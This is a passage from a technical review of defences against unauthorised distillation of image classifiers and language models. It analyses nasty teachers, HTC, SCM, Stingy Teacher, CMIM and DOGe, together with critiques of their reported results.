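This seems to contradict the finding by Ma and colleagues that higher temperatures generally make a nasty teacher more harmful, but the two losses treat the student's outputs differently. Ordinary distillation softens the outputs of both teacher and student, so to match the targets perfectly a student must reproduce the teacher's full logit gaps, with truck 9 above dog. HTC, as Jandial and colleagues write it, compares the softened targets with the student's unsoftened probabilities. To match the HTC row, a student needs to put truck only 0.18 above dog (9 divided by 50) and cat 0.29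 above truck. The false resemblance to a truck remains, but it is now smaller than the right answer's lead.

In practice they also multiplied the teacher's part of the loss by a factor between 1 and 50. The table assumes a factor of 1, and a larger factor gives the label less weight.

The last two rows of the table are very similar, which suggests that HTC may succeed by acting like label smoothing, since distillation approaches label smoothing as the temperature rises. With three classes the student can learn little else, but with 100 classes, small differences among the wrong classes could still carry information, so only an experiment can settle how much the teacher contributes.

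### Averaging a chain of models

The other method, Sequence of Contrastive Models (SCM), tries to recover the hidden resemblances between classes. The copier uses the defender's own loss to train a new network to classify correctly while differing as much as possible from the nasty teacher. The copier can repeat this step, training each network to differ from the one before, and Jandial and colleagues used chains of up to four models, including the nasty teacher. The student then learns from the true labels and the averaged outputs of the models in the chain.

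Suppose the second network in the chain gives the cat logits of 10, 8 and 0. Averaging these with the nasty teacher's 10, 0 and 9 gives 10, 4 and 4.5. At temperature 4 the probabilities are 0.68, 0.15 and 0.17, with a single peak at the right class. The KL divergence from the normal teacher falls from 0.63 to 0.10. The average still does not show that the cat looks more like a dog than a truck, but it no longer makes the cat look strongly like a truck. Jandial and colleagues expect averaging to weaken resemblances that appear in only one model and preserve those that several models share.

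They checked this by measuring the divergence between the averaged outputs and those of the original, undefended teacher. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the divergence fell from 14.6 for the nasty teacher alone to 5.8 for the average. For ResNet-50 it fell from 10.5 to 5.3, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.44 to 0.25. SCM therefore removes around half of the distortion.

With a nasty ResNet-18 as the teacher, their students reached these accuracies, including skeptical students that they trained themselves for comparison:

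| Data | Student | Undistilled baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Skeptical | HTC | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 89.58% | 89.30% | 31.73% | 90.53% | 90.03% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain CNN | 58.38% | 62.35% | 58.62% | 58.38% | 61.21% | 61.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 66.89% | 71.01% | 71.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 70.00% | 74.04% | 75.23% |
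| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 55.69% | 61.00% | 0.85% | 47.37% | 56.28% | 61.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30% | 63.45% | 23.78% | 54.78% | 60.46% | 62.09% |

HTC and SCM beat the undistilled baseline in all 13 combinations that Jandial and colleagues tried, including those with a ResNet-50 teacher. SCM's margins ranged from 0.90 to 5.32 points. HTC's smallest margin was 0.11 points, and its two smallest were both on Tiny-ImageNet. Such small gains deserve some suspicion because the researchers searched many combinations of temperature, $\alpha$ and multiplier for their own methods but trained the baseline students with fixed settings.

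SCM's larger margins are harder to dismiss, but they do not necessarily come from the protected model. Every network in the chain after the first learns from the copier's labels. The copier would need the labelled training pictures and enough computing power to train up to three extra networks. Somebody with those resources could train a normal ResNet-18 instead, which is what these experiments used as the normal teacher. On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 reached 72.75% with that teacher, more than it did with SCM, although ShuffleNetV2 did better with SCM.

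A real owner would presumably have better data than the copier, since otherwise the copier would have little reason to copy the model. Jandial and colleagues reply that copiers may get the same data anyway, since vendors can resell it, it can leak, and many private collections resemble public ones. The results in the table all come from copiers with the full training set. The researchers also tried HTC with between 10% and 90% of the pictures, and it beat ordinary distillation from the nasty teacher at every amount, by about 15% when the copier had 10% of the pictures. That comparison measures how much of the nasty teacher's harm HTC avoids. The copier gains from the teacher only if its student does better than the same student would on those pictures without a teacher.

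### Markov distillation and the comparison with label smoothing

In *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, En-Hui Yang and Linfeng Ye compare students with the label-smoothing baseline instead of the undistilled one. They call a teacher KD-resistant (resistant to knowledge distillation) with respect to a given method if students trained with that method do not beat the label-smoothing baseline. They argue that nasty teachers are resistant to the best earlier methods but "fully distillable" with the method they propose.

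Markov distillation needs only the teacher's inputs and outputs. The paper reports that it also beats ordinary distillation by a large margin when the teacher is undefended, and that it can transfer knowledge from a teacher trained in one domain to a student in another.

Ye and colleagues later compared Markov distillation with other methods on nasty teachers, including Keser and Toreyin's Averager student (2023). That method averages the teacher's outputs over all pictures with the same label and uses the result as the soft target for that class. If the teacher's output has a false peak at truck for one cat picture and at ship for another, averaging makes both peaks smaller. The test also included VGG16 and VGG11, two older image networks.

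| Data | Nasty teacher and student | Label smoothing | Ordinary distillation | HTC | Averager | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, VGG11 | 71.94% | 71.40% | 70.77% | 71.58% | 73.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65% | 72.44% | 70.75% | 72.83% | 72.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, VGG11 | 71.94% | 72.01% | 70.16% | 71.94% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76% | 78.41% | 77.94% | 78.33% | 78.92% |
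| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56% | 63.27% | 63.50% | 64.43% | 64.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61% | 59.57% | 60.98% | 60.31% | 61.55% |

Markov distillation is the only method that beats label smoothing in all six rows, but in three of them its margin is between 0.05 and 0.16 points. The figures are averages of three runs, but when Kundu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiments with skeptical students, the results had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.50 points. The three larger margins, of 0.93 to 1.50 points, are better evidence. Yang and Ye worked on both studies, so this is not an independent check of their method.

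HTC does much worse here than in Jandial and colleagues' own tests, and it beats label smoothing in only one row. This fits the suspicion that much of its advantage over the undistilled baseline came from smoother targets. However, the two studies used different networks and training settings, and the nasty teachers here were mild because Ye and colleagues limited the teachers' loss of accuracy to half a point. They did not test SCM.

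A copier can also try several methods and keep the best student. Ye and colleagues also tested decoupled distillation, which splits the loss into one part for the true class and another for the wrong classes, and was not designed to defeat a defence. With this method, the student of the nasty ResNet-50 in the fourth row reached 79.26%, higher than with Markov distillation, but the two ShuffleNetV2 students reached only 6.24% and 31.55%. Even without Markov distillation, at least one of the methods they tried beat label smoothing in five of the six rows, though in one row by only 0.07 points. By Yang and Ye's definition, these nasty teachers were mostly distillable with existing methods.

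### Copiers without labels or pictures

Most of these methods rely on true labels, so copying is harder without them. Jandial and colleagues tested HTC on the usual training images with the labels removed, so the student learned only from the nasty teacher's softened outputs. On CIFAR-10, the plain CNN's accuracy rose from 82.64% with ordinary distillation to 87.48% with HTC. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2's accuracy rose from 64.41% to 74.17%, close to the 74.43% it reached with a normal teacher and labels.

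This is a real gain for the copier, who could not have trained a classifier on those pictures without labels or a teacher. The nasty teacher had trained on the same pictures, so its top class probably matched the missing label almost every time, and HTC does not change the top class. The gain therefore does not require any hidden resemblances between classes. A copier with unlabelled pictures that the teacher had never seen would get more wrong labels.

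HTC also helped students that had no real pictures to train on. Jandial and colleagues added it to DAFL, which trains a generator to produce artificial pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 41.79% to 52.96% for MobileNetV2, from 70.04% to 76.29% for ShuffleNetV2, and from 16.38% to only 26.03% for the plain CNN.

Kundu and colleagues adapted the skeptical student to this setting by having its side classifier learn from the teacher and then teach the final classifier. They used a different generator method and trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. When the copier could also see where the teacher's internal layers responded most strongly, the skeptical design raised the accuracy of a student trained from a nasty ResNet-50 from 80.34% to 86.14%.

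Without that internal information, the ordinary student scored 20.95% and the skeptical one 79.93%. Most of this gap has nothing to do with the defence, because with a normal ResNet-50 teacher they scored almost the same, 22.08% and 80.71% respectively. The ordinary student failed because the training method worked badly for it. The skeptical design fixed that problem, and making the teacher nasty then lowered the student's score by less than a point.

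### Using the chain as a stronger defence

A defender can also use the networks in an SCM chain. Jandial and colleagues noticed that a nasty teacher usually has few false peaks relative to the number of classes, while networks further along the chain have more. They suspected that more false peaks would confuse a student more, so they tried releasing an early network from the chain in place of the nasty teacher.

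For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of a ShuffleNetV2 student from 79.73% to 73.23% and that of a MobileNetV2 student from 31.73% to 22.12%. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 fell from 63.16% to 54.00%. The plain CNN, which the original nasty teacher had not harmed on CIFAR-100, fell from 58.93% to 54.26%, about 4 points below its undistilled baseline.

The released teacher is less accurate, so the students might have done worse for that reason alone. To check, the researchers stopped training an ordinary nasty ResNet-18 early, at about the same accuracy. Its ShuffleNetV2 student scored 87.81%, higher than the student of the fully trained nasty teacher, so lower accuracy does not explain the stronger protection.

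This version of the defence reduces the teacher's accuracy more than the original does. The CIFAR-10 teacher's accuracy is 92.99%, compared with 94.28% for the original nasty teacher and 95.09% for a normal one, so it makes about 43% more mistakes than the normal teacher. The CIFAR-100 teacher drops from 77.96% to 75.44%. Jandial and colleagues tested the stronger defence only on students trained by standard distillation. They did not try HTC or SCM on it, although their results suggest that a copier would.

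### Why the false peaks can be undone

Self-undermining distillation distorts the teacher's outputs but removes little information from them. The top class is still correct, since the defence has to preserve it for users. A copier with labels can also tell which peaks are false. If a picture is labelled "cat", a high score for "truck" either reflects a real resemblance or comes from the defence, and the copier can safely give it less weight in both cases.

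The defender has to set the teacher's outputs before knowing how the copier will use them. The defender trains the nasty teacher to give misleading probabilities at one temperature, with one kind of loss in mind. The copier can choose another temperature, teach a different part of the network, or average the outputs over many pictures or several models. The copier can also keep trying until a student does well on test pictures.

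Ye and colleagues give a more general reason. They argue that a student gains from a teacher when the teacher responds differently to different pictures of the same class, because those differences contain information that the label does not. They measured this variation at a range of temperatures and found that it is still relatively high in nasty teachers and the other earlier defences when the temperature is well chosen.

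The variation may be useful even when the peaks are at the wrong classes. Suppose a nasty teacher gives a high score for truck to every cat that looks like a dog, and a high score for ship to every cat that looks like a fox. These scores still separate the dog-like cats from the fox-like ones, so a student that learns to make the same distinction has learned a real visual difference between the pictures.

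## Sparse and concentrated outputs: leaving the student little beyond the label

A nasty teacher falsifies the probabilities of the wrong classes. A defender can instead try to remove the information in those probabilities, so that a copier has nothing to correct. A model that always returned an uninformative output would achieve this but, as Ullah and Khojasteh point out, would be useless to its customers. Two less drastic defences keep the right answer and reduce the other information in the output. The Stingy Teacher releases only a few probabilities for each picture. CMIM, short for "conditional mutual information minimized", trains a classifier to give almost the same output for all pictures of the same class.

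### Releasing only a few probabilities

Ma and colleagues proposed the Stingy Teacher in 2022, in the same paper where they attributed the damage nasty teachers do to sparsity. It needs no training. The defender keeps a finished classifier's logits for the top few classes and sets the rest to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities exactly zero. The normal teacher's logits for the cat photograph are 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for truck. If the defender keeps two classes, a student working at temperature 4 gets probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 instead of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The top class and the ratio between cat and dog stay the same.

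Ma and colleagues argue that this hurts a student because it cannot tell the kept classes apart and so gives wrong answers. That seems too strong at temperature 4, where the target still clearly favours cat, but it makes more sense at high temperatures. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes keeps 20 of them, and its top logit is 5.5 above the next. At temperature 20, the runner-up gets about three quarters as much probability as the top class. To bring the total probability of the 80 excluded classes down to 1%, the student would have to push their logits roughly 120 below those of the kept classes. It therefore has to learn a gap of about 120 between kept and excluded classes and a gap of only 5.5 between the right answer and the runner-up, and errors in the first can easily exceed the second. At temperature 4, the runner-up gets only a quarter as much probability as the top class, and the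 gap between kept and excluded classes shrinks to about 24.

Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, measured the damage on CIFAR-100 with students trained at temperature 20. Their Stingy Teacher kept a fifth of the classes. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the teacher:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ShuffleNetV2 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled baseline) | – | 72.10% | 78.28% |
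| Normal | 77.55% | 74.00% | 79.27% |
| Nasty | 76.88% | 67.14% | 73.87% |
| Stingy | 77.55% | 46.46% | 54.22% |
| Adversarial sparse | 77.85% | 43.18% | 65.05% |

The last row is Yilmaz and Keles's own defence. A Stingy Teacher's full logits still exist inside the software, so they wanted to build sparse outputs into the weights. Training a network to reproduce ordinary sparse outputs gave little protection, and its ResNet-18 student scored 76.16%. They then made adversarial versions of the training pictures, altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. They recorded a normal network's outputs for the altered pictures, kept the top 7% of the logits, and trained the teacher to give similar outputs for the unaltered pictures while still classifying them correctly.

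The defence depended on sparsity. In a test with ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, the student scored 65.90% with the sparse teacher and 79.69% with the version without sparsity, more than it scored with no teacher. The sparse teacher was 1.67 points less accurate than a normal one.

Jandial and colleagues object that releasing fewer probabilities also hurts users, because many applications need the score for every class. Truncation can also hurt the student when the teacher's owner wants it to succeed. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, proved that storing only a language model's top probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and found that this led to worse students.

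### Giving every picture of a class the same output

A Stingy Teacher still gives different probabilities for different pictures of cats. Ye and colleagues argue that a student learns from these differences, and CMIM is designed to eliminate them. Suppose a teacher answers every picture of a cat with 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. The student's target then depends only on the label, so distillation becomes a kind of label smoothing, and a copier who already has labels could record the target for each class once and stop querying.

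A single output for a whole class differs from ordinary label smoothing because dog and truck have different probabilities, and that difference can help a student. The Averager student learns from this kind of target, and it beat label smoothing when its teacher was a nasty ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet. Giving every image in a class the same output is therefore not enough to make a teacher undistillable. Ye and colleagues agree that concentration alone is not enough, and their ideal is a single output per class that is close to the plain label.

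They measure concentration with conditional mutual information (CMI):

$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_X,\,s_Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is a picture, $Y$ is its true class and $q_X$ is the teacher's output for $X$. $\hat Y$ is a class drawn at random from that output, and $s_Y$ is the average output over all pictures of class $Y$. CMI is the average KL divergence of each output from its class average. It measures how much the picture helps predict $\hat Y$ for someone who already knows the true class.

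For example, a teacher with two classes might output (0.9, 0.1) for one cat picture and (0.7, 0.3) for another, so the class average is (0.8, 0.2). The first output diverges from the average by 0.037 and the second by 0.028, which gives a CMI of about 0.032. If both outputs were (0.8, 0.2), the CMI would be zero.

A nasty teacher raises CMI, which is the opposite of what this defence aims to do. Yilmaz and Keles picked a reference picture from each of two CIFAR-100 classes and measured how far the outputs for other pictures of the class diverged from the output for the reference. The average divergences were 0.0008 and 0.0016 for a normal ResNet-18, and 0.49 and 1.07 for a nasty one. CMI can also be used to train teachers that are better to learn from, as Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2024) did in *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual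 Information*. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) adapts it to defend language models.

### Why the loss covers every temperature

Outputs that look alike at temperature 1 can differ considerably after softening. Suppose a normal teacher gives a picture of a cat logits of 10, 6 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, and gives a picture of another cat, sitting on a truck, logits of 10, 0 and 6. At temperature 1 both outputs put 0.98 on cat, and the CMI of the pair is 0.012. At temperature 4 the CMI rises to 0.068, because the first output now gives much more probability to dog and the second to truck. At temperature 20 it drops to 0.007, because all the probabilities are now similar. Ye and colleagues found the same rise and fall for three CIFAR-100 classes in a normal ResNet-50, with peaks at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4.

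A defender who minimised CMI only at temperature 1 would leave that peak for the copier to find. CMIM therefore penalises the highest value at any temperature:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\sum_y P(y)\,\max_{0\le a\le\beta} I_y(a)$$

The cross-entropy keeps the answers correct. $P(y)$ is the share of pictures in class $y$, and $I_y(a)$ is that class's CMI, computed after raising the output probabilities to the power $a$, which is equivalent to using temperature $1/a$. $\beta$ limits the range of powers, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Each class has its own maximum because a copier could choose a different temperature for each class.

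A maximum over a continuous range is awkward to train on, so Ye and colleagues draw $N$ powers at random and use a smooth approximation:

$$\max_a I_y(a)\approx\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{k\,I_y(a_i)}\Big)$$

The larger $k$ is, the more the highest value dominates. For the three values in the example, the plain average is 0.029 and the maximum is 0.068. With $k=25$, a setting used in the experiments, the formula gives 0.039. $k$ could not go much higher, because above 30 the exponentials often became too large for the software.

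### Updating the averages and the weights in turn

Computing CMI requires the class averages, which change whenever the network's weights change. CMIM stores an estimated average for each class and each power, because recomputing the averages over the whole training set at each step would be far too slow. With 100 classes and 25 powers, it stores 2,500 small distributions.

The average KL divergence from a set of outputs to a single distribution is lowest when that distribution is their mean, so training can alternate between two minimisations. At the start of each pass through the data, the defender draws a new set of powers. For every batch, the defender samples some pictures of each class, applies the powers to the network's outputs and stores each class's mean. The defender then holds the means fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which pulls each output towards its class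 mean while keeping the top class correct. Ye and colleagues say this makes training slightly longer. The finished network runs like any other, and customers receive its outputs unaltered.

### The seven rival defences

Ye and colleagues compared CMIM with seven other defences, including three that perturb the outputs of a trained classifier. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) divides such methods into those that always preserve accuracy and those that give up some accuracy to perturb the outputs more.

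Reverse sigmoid perturbation (RSP) belongs to the first group and shifts the probabilities deceptively without changing the top class. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) notes that it fails against a copier who uses only that class. Maximising angular deviation (MAD) mixes the true output with a second distribution, chosen so that a proxy student's weight update points as far as possible from the direction the true output would cause. A mixing weight sets how much accuracy the owner gives up, although Ye and colleagues used a variant that left accuracy unchanged. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a later method that replaces MAD's heuristic search with a provably optimal one, but the comparison did not include it. Accuracy-preserving generative perturbation (APGP) distorts the outputs with a small extra network that the owner can attach to any finished model.

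Perturbation is particularly difficult with confident classifiers. When Ullah and Khojasteh adapted a language-model defence to image classifiers, weak perturbations had no effect and strong ones did too much damage, because the method did not adjust for how far the top class was ahead of the others.

The other methods compared were the nasty teacher, the semantic nasty teacher, the Stingy Teacher and a teacher trained with label smoothing. The semantic version uses word embeddings, which represent word meanings as numbers, to break up the resemblances between related classes. Label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher, though it is not meant as a defence, because it packs the network's responses to each class into tight clusters.

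The researchers attacked each teacher with seven distillation methods: ordinary distillation, decoupled distillation, Markov distillation, HTC, the Averager, DIST and Knockoff Nets. DIST trains the student to preserve the relations between the teacher's predictions instead of their exact values. Knockoff Nets needs only images and the teacher's predictions for them.

### The results

The table gives the best student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 minus that of the same network trained alone with label smoothing, in percentage points. A positive number means that, by Yang and Ye's definition, the defence failed. The differences are calculated from the accuracies because Ye and colleagues overlook the best student in one row, and some of the arrows they print beside the accuracies point the wrong way.

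| Defence | VGG16 to VGG11 | VGG16 to ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-50 to VGG11 | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| APGP | +0.33 | +1.10 | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| RSP | +0.10 | +0.90 | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Nasty teacher | +1.50 | +0.18 | +0.09 | +0.50 |
| Semantic nasty teacher | +0.34 | +0.52 | +0.38 | +0.06 |
| Stingy Teacher | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
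| Label-smoothed teacher | +0.06 | +0.87 | +0.05 | +0.61 |
| CMIM | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The pattern continues on the other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best students of CMIM teachers were 0.25 and 0.03 points below the baseline, while the best students under four rival defences were 0.32 to 1.11 points above it. Ye and colleagues considered only CMIM and the Stingy Teacher practical for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs. There, the best students of the CMIM teacher were 0.20 and 0.07 points below the baseline, and those of the Stingy Teacher were 0.13 and 0.32 points above it.

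The strongest evidence for CMIM is its consistency. Across eight teacher–student pairs and seven distillation methods, none of the 56 students distilled from CMIM teachers beat label smoothing. For each of the 38 combinations of rival defence and teacher–student pair, at least one method produced a student that did.

However, the margins are small on both sides. CMIM passes by 0.03 to 0.25 points. The rivals fail by a median of 0.31 points, and by less than a quarter of a point in 17 of the 38 combinations. Under the definition, a Stingy Teacher that adds 0.02 points counts as distillable and a CMIM teacher that falls 0.03 short counts as undistillable, though a copier would hardly notice the difference.

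### How well the word "undistillable" holds up

Random variation between training runs is often larger than these margins. For the ResNet-50 and VGG11 pair on CIFAR-100, the best CMIM student scored 71.86% over three runs with a reported spread of 0.28, and the baseline scored 71.94% with a spread of 0.09. Ye and colleagues therefore retrained this pair with five random seeds. The label-smoothed student scored higher all five times, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 32 times, so it is fairly good evidence, but only for this pair and for DIST, the one method they repeated. They did not repeat the closest case, a 0.03-point difference on Tiny-ImageNet.

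The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. Ye and colleagues tried 13 strengths of label smoothing, from 0.01 to 0.9, and write that they selected the value whose accuracy exceeded that of all the distilled students. This cannot be true as written, because many students of the rival defences beat the baseline. If they meant only the students of CMIM teachers, they chose the baseline so that CMIM would pass. They may instead have picked the most accurate of the 13, as a real copier would. But a real copier would search just as hard for good distillation settings, and they tried only one fixed setting for most of the seven distillation methods.

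Temperature was one of those fixed settings. Students used temperature 4 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, unless the method specified another, and temperature 1 on ImageNet. Ye and colleagues' explanation for the rivals' failure depends on a copier who tunes the temperature, but they did not test such a copier against CMIM or any other defence.

The test of HTC was also unusually weak. Jandial and colleagues searched temperatures up to 100 or 200 and teacher weights from 0.1 to 0.9, but Ye and colleagues fixed the temperature at 20 and list a teacher weight of 0.01. If that weight is defined as it is for ordinary distillation, where they set it to 0.9, their HTC students learned almost entirely from labels. Ye and colleagues did not test Skeptical Students.

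CMIM's settings also matter at this scale. When Ye and colleagues varied $k$ for the VGG16 and ShuffleNetV2 pair, the student's accuracy only ranged from 72.52% to 72.67%. The student matched the label-smoothing baseline of 72.65% at $k=1$ and exceeded it by 0.02 points at $k=2$. The results may be difficult to reproduce, because the appendix lists settings for a method called ISTM, including a binary search that does not appear in the published algorithm.

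Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is empirical and that a formal proof of undistillability is still an open problem. Their experiments support the weaker conclusion that a copier who already has the labels, and uses standard methods without much tuning, has little reason to query a CMIM teacher. It is harder to tell how much the defence takes away from such a copier, because the comparison does not include an undefended teacher.

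### Why the older defences look so mild

Ordinary distillation from nasty and Stingy Teachers did far less harm in Ye and colleagues' test than in earlier experiments. With a nasty ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, the student fell 5.50 points short of the undistilled baseline in Ma and colleagues' 2021 experiment, but only 0.35 points short of label smoothing in Ye and colleagues' test. With a Stingy Teacher and the same pair of networks, Yilmaz and Keles found a loss of 24.06 points, while Ye and colleagues found a gain of 0.20.

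The main reason is probably the student's temperature, which was 20 in both earlier experiments and 4 in the later one. The Stingy Teacher involves no training that could have gone differently, although Ye and colleagues also kept a tenth of the classes instead of a fifth. Their result fits the arithmetic above, in which a low temperature leaves the right answer well ahead of the other kept classes.

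Their nasty teachers were also weaker. Ye and colleagues limited the drop in accuracy to half a point, and they printed the nasty teacher's loss function without the temperature that Ma and colleagues had used. If they trained with the loss function as printed, their nasty teachers learned to distort the unsoftened probabilities, which a student doesn't normally learn from.

Some students in the comparison still performed badly. Decoupled distillation from the MAD-protected ResNet-50 gave a ResNet-18 student only 43.73% accuracy, and Knockoff Nets got 2.57% from the same network protected by APGP. CMIM does not work by making students this inaccurate, so ordinary distillation from its CIFAR-100 teachers gave students within 0.55 points of the baseline.

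### What CMIM costs users

CMIM is unusual among these defences because it tends to make the teacher more accurate. Ye and colleagues suggest that concentrated outputs make the classes easier to separate.

| Data | Teacher | Normal training | CMIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 73.75% | 73.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 77.81% | 78.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 65.39% | 65.99% |
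| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 66.14% | 66.93% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.31% | 73.69% |

The largest gain in the table, 0.91 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, is uncertain because the CMIM-trained network scores 77.93% elsewhere in the same paper, which would reduce the gain to 0.12 points. Nine other networks on that dataset gained between 0.05 and 1.32 points, so CMIM does not seem to reduce accuracy. Plain label smoothing also raised accuracy, to 73.90% for VGG16, slightly above CMIM, and to 78.45% for ResNet-50.

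Users who rely on the teacher's probabilities may still lose useful information. The differences between its outputs for two cat pictures help a student, but they also help a customer see which pictures are doubtful. A teacher with perfectly concentrated outputs would report the same confidence for a clear photograph as for a blurred one. In practice, CMIM does not concentrate outputs that much. Ye and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100 it was 11.24% for the CMIM ResNet-50, 9.42% for a normal one and 16.47% for a nasty one, so the CMIM teacher's confidence is somewhat less reliable than a normal teacher's but much more reliable than a nasty teacher's.

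The outputs also cannot have collapsed completely on new pictures. A CMIM teacher with 78.72% accuracy misclassifies about a fifth of the test pictures, so its outputs for pictures of the same class still differ. The training loss measures concentration only on the owner's training pictures. A copier who queries the teacher with other pictures may see more variation, though some of it will be mistakes.

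### Copiers who have no labels

Yang and Ye's definition assumes that the copier has labels. CMIM's ideal output would be very useful to a copier who has only unlabelled pictures. If the teacher gives one nearly certain answer for each class, every query returns a clear label, and a more accurate teacher returns fewer wrong labels.

Of the methods compared, Knockoff Nets comes closest to this situation because it can work without true labels. When it copied CMIM teachers, its students scored between 60.58% and 66.89% on CIFAR-100, 5 to 13 points below the label-smoothing baseline. Under the definition, all of them are failures, but a copier without labels might still find such a classifier useful.

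## Retraining a language model so that its outputs teach badly

The owner of a language model has less room to spoil its outputs than the owner of a classifier. If the service releases only text, the student learns from the same words that the customer reads, so the owner can't spoil the training data without changing those words. Each changed token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small change early in an answer can make the rest go wrong.

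Researchers have tried three ways of changing a language model's parameters to make it hard to copy: retraining the final layer, multiplying the logits by a learned matrix, and adjusting the whole model with reinforcement learning. Retraining the final layer is the only one they report testing on students that learned solely from the defended model's text.

### DOGe: moving away from a proxy student

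Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain only the layer that turns the network's internal state into a logit for each token. The name stands for Defensive Output Generation. The defender records the teacher's own answers to a set of questions and trains the layer on them, with this loss at each token:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{T}(1)\big)-\lambda\,m\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}(\tau),\,p^{P}(\tau)\big)$$

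Here $y$ is the recorded token, $p^T$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p^P$ for those of a frozen proxy student. The mask $m$ is 1 in the reasoning trace and 0 in the final answer, so the second term disturbs only the working. A sum has one right answer but many possible workings, and the mask takes advantage of that. (Li and colleagues print a plus sign before $\lambda$, but their text and their derivation both call for the divergence to grow.)

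DOGe's loss resembles the nasty teacher's, except that it pushes the teacher's outputs away from those of a weaker proxy model instead of a normal copy of the teacher. Li and colleagues assume that students learn well from text like the proxy's, so text unlike it should teach badly. This is debatable, because an undefended teacher's outputs also differ from a small student's, and those differences are what the copier hopes to learn. They give a theorem that students of the defended teacher will do worse. However, it assumes that moving away from the proxy makes outputs hard for other students to learn, which is most of what they set out to prove.

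The second term most strongly rewards the teacher for raising the probability of tokens to which the proxy gives almost no probability, and only the cross-entropy keeps those tokens out of the teacher's output. Suppose the teacher has written "she has 9 eggs", and both it and the proxy give "left" a probability of 0.7, "remaining" 0.2999 and some Chinese word 0.0001. If the teacher swaps the probabilities of the two English words, the KL divergence at temperature 1 rises from zero to 0.34. If it instead moves a tenth of its probability to the Chinese word, the divergence rises to 0.60.

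### What DOGe did to teachers and students

Li and colleagues defended two teachers of 7 and 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (itself a product of distillation) and Qwen3-8B. They trained the final layer for just 100 steps on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then tested on GSM8K, the harder problems in MATH, the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA. With the DeepSeek teacher, accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

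| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defended teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The Qwen3-8B teacher gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, while its students lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute the teachers' gains to more robust reasoning. Extra training on maths questions might explain the gains equally well, and the paper reports no teacher trained with the cross-entropy loss alone to compare against.

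They also define the baseline for the students' losses in two different ways. In the captions, it is the unmodified student before any distillation, and in the main text, it is a student distilled from the undefended teacher. If the captions are right, the copier would have done better not to query the teacher at all, but if the text is right, some of these students may still have gained from querying it.

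The largest loss, the Gemma student's on CommonsenseQA, probably came from failing to give usable answers rather than from bad reasoning. Li and colleagues describe the result as about five times worse than the original. Since the score fell by 39 points, that implies a drop from roughly 49% to 10%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among the test's five options.

The damage extended well beyond the maths questions used for training, and a second proxy changed the results by less than a point. The results were much more sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. At 0.00001 the defence gave only modest protection, at 0.00003 it gave the results above, and at 0.0001 both teacher and student scored nearly zero. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation, since an owner may need several training runs to find a workable value. It also complicates comparisons, because *Protecting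 Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests DOGe as a rival method using the published 0.00003, which may not suit another teacher.

### The text that DOGe teachers write

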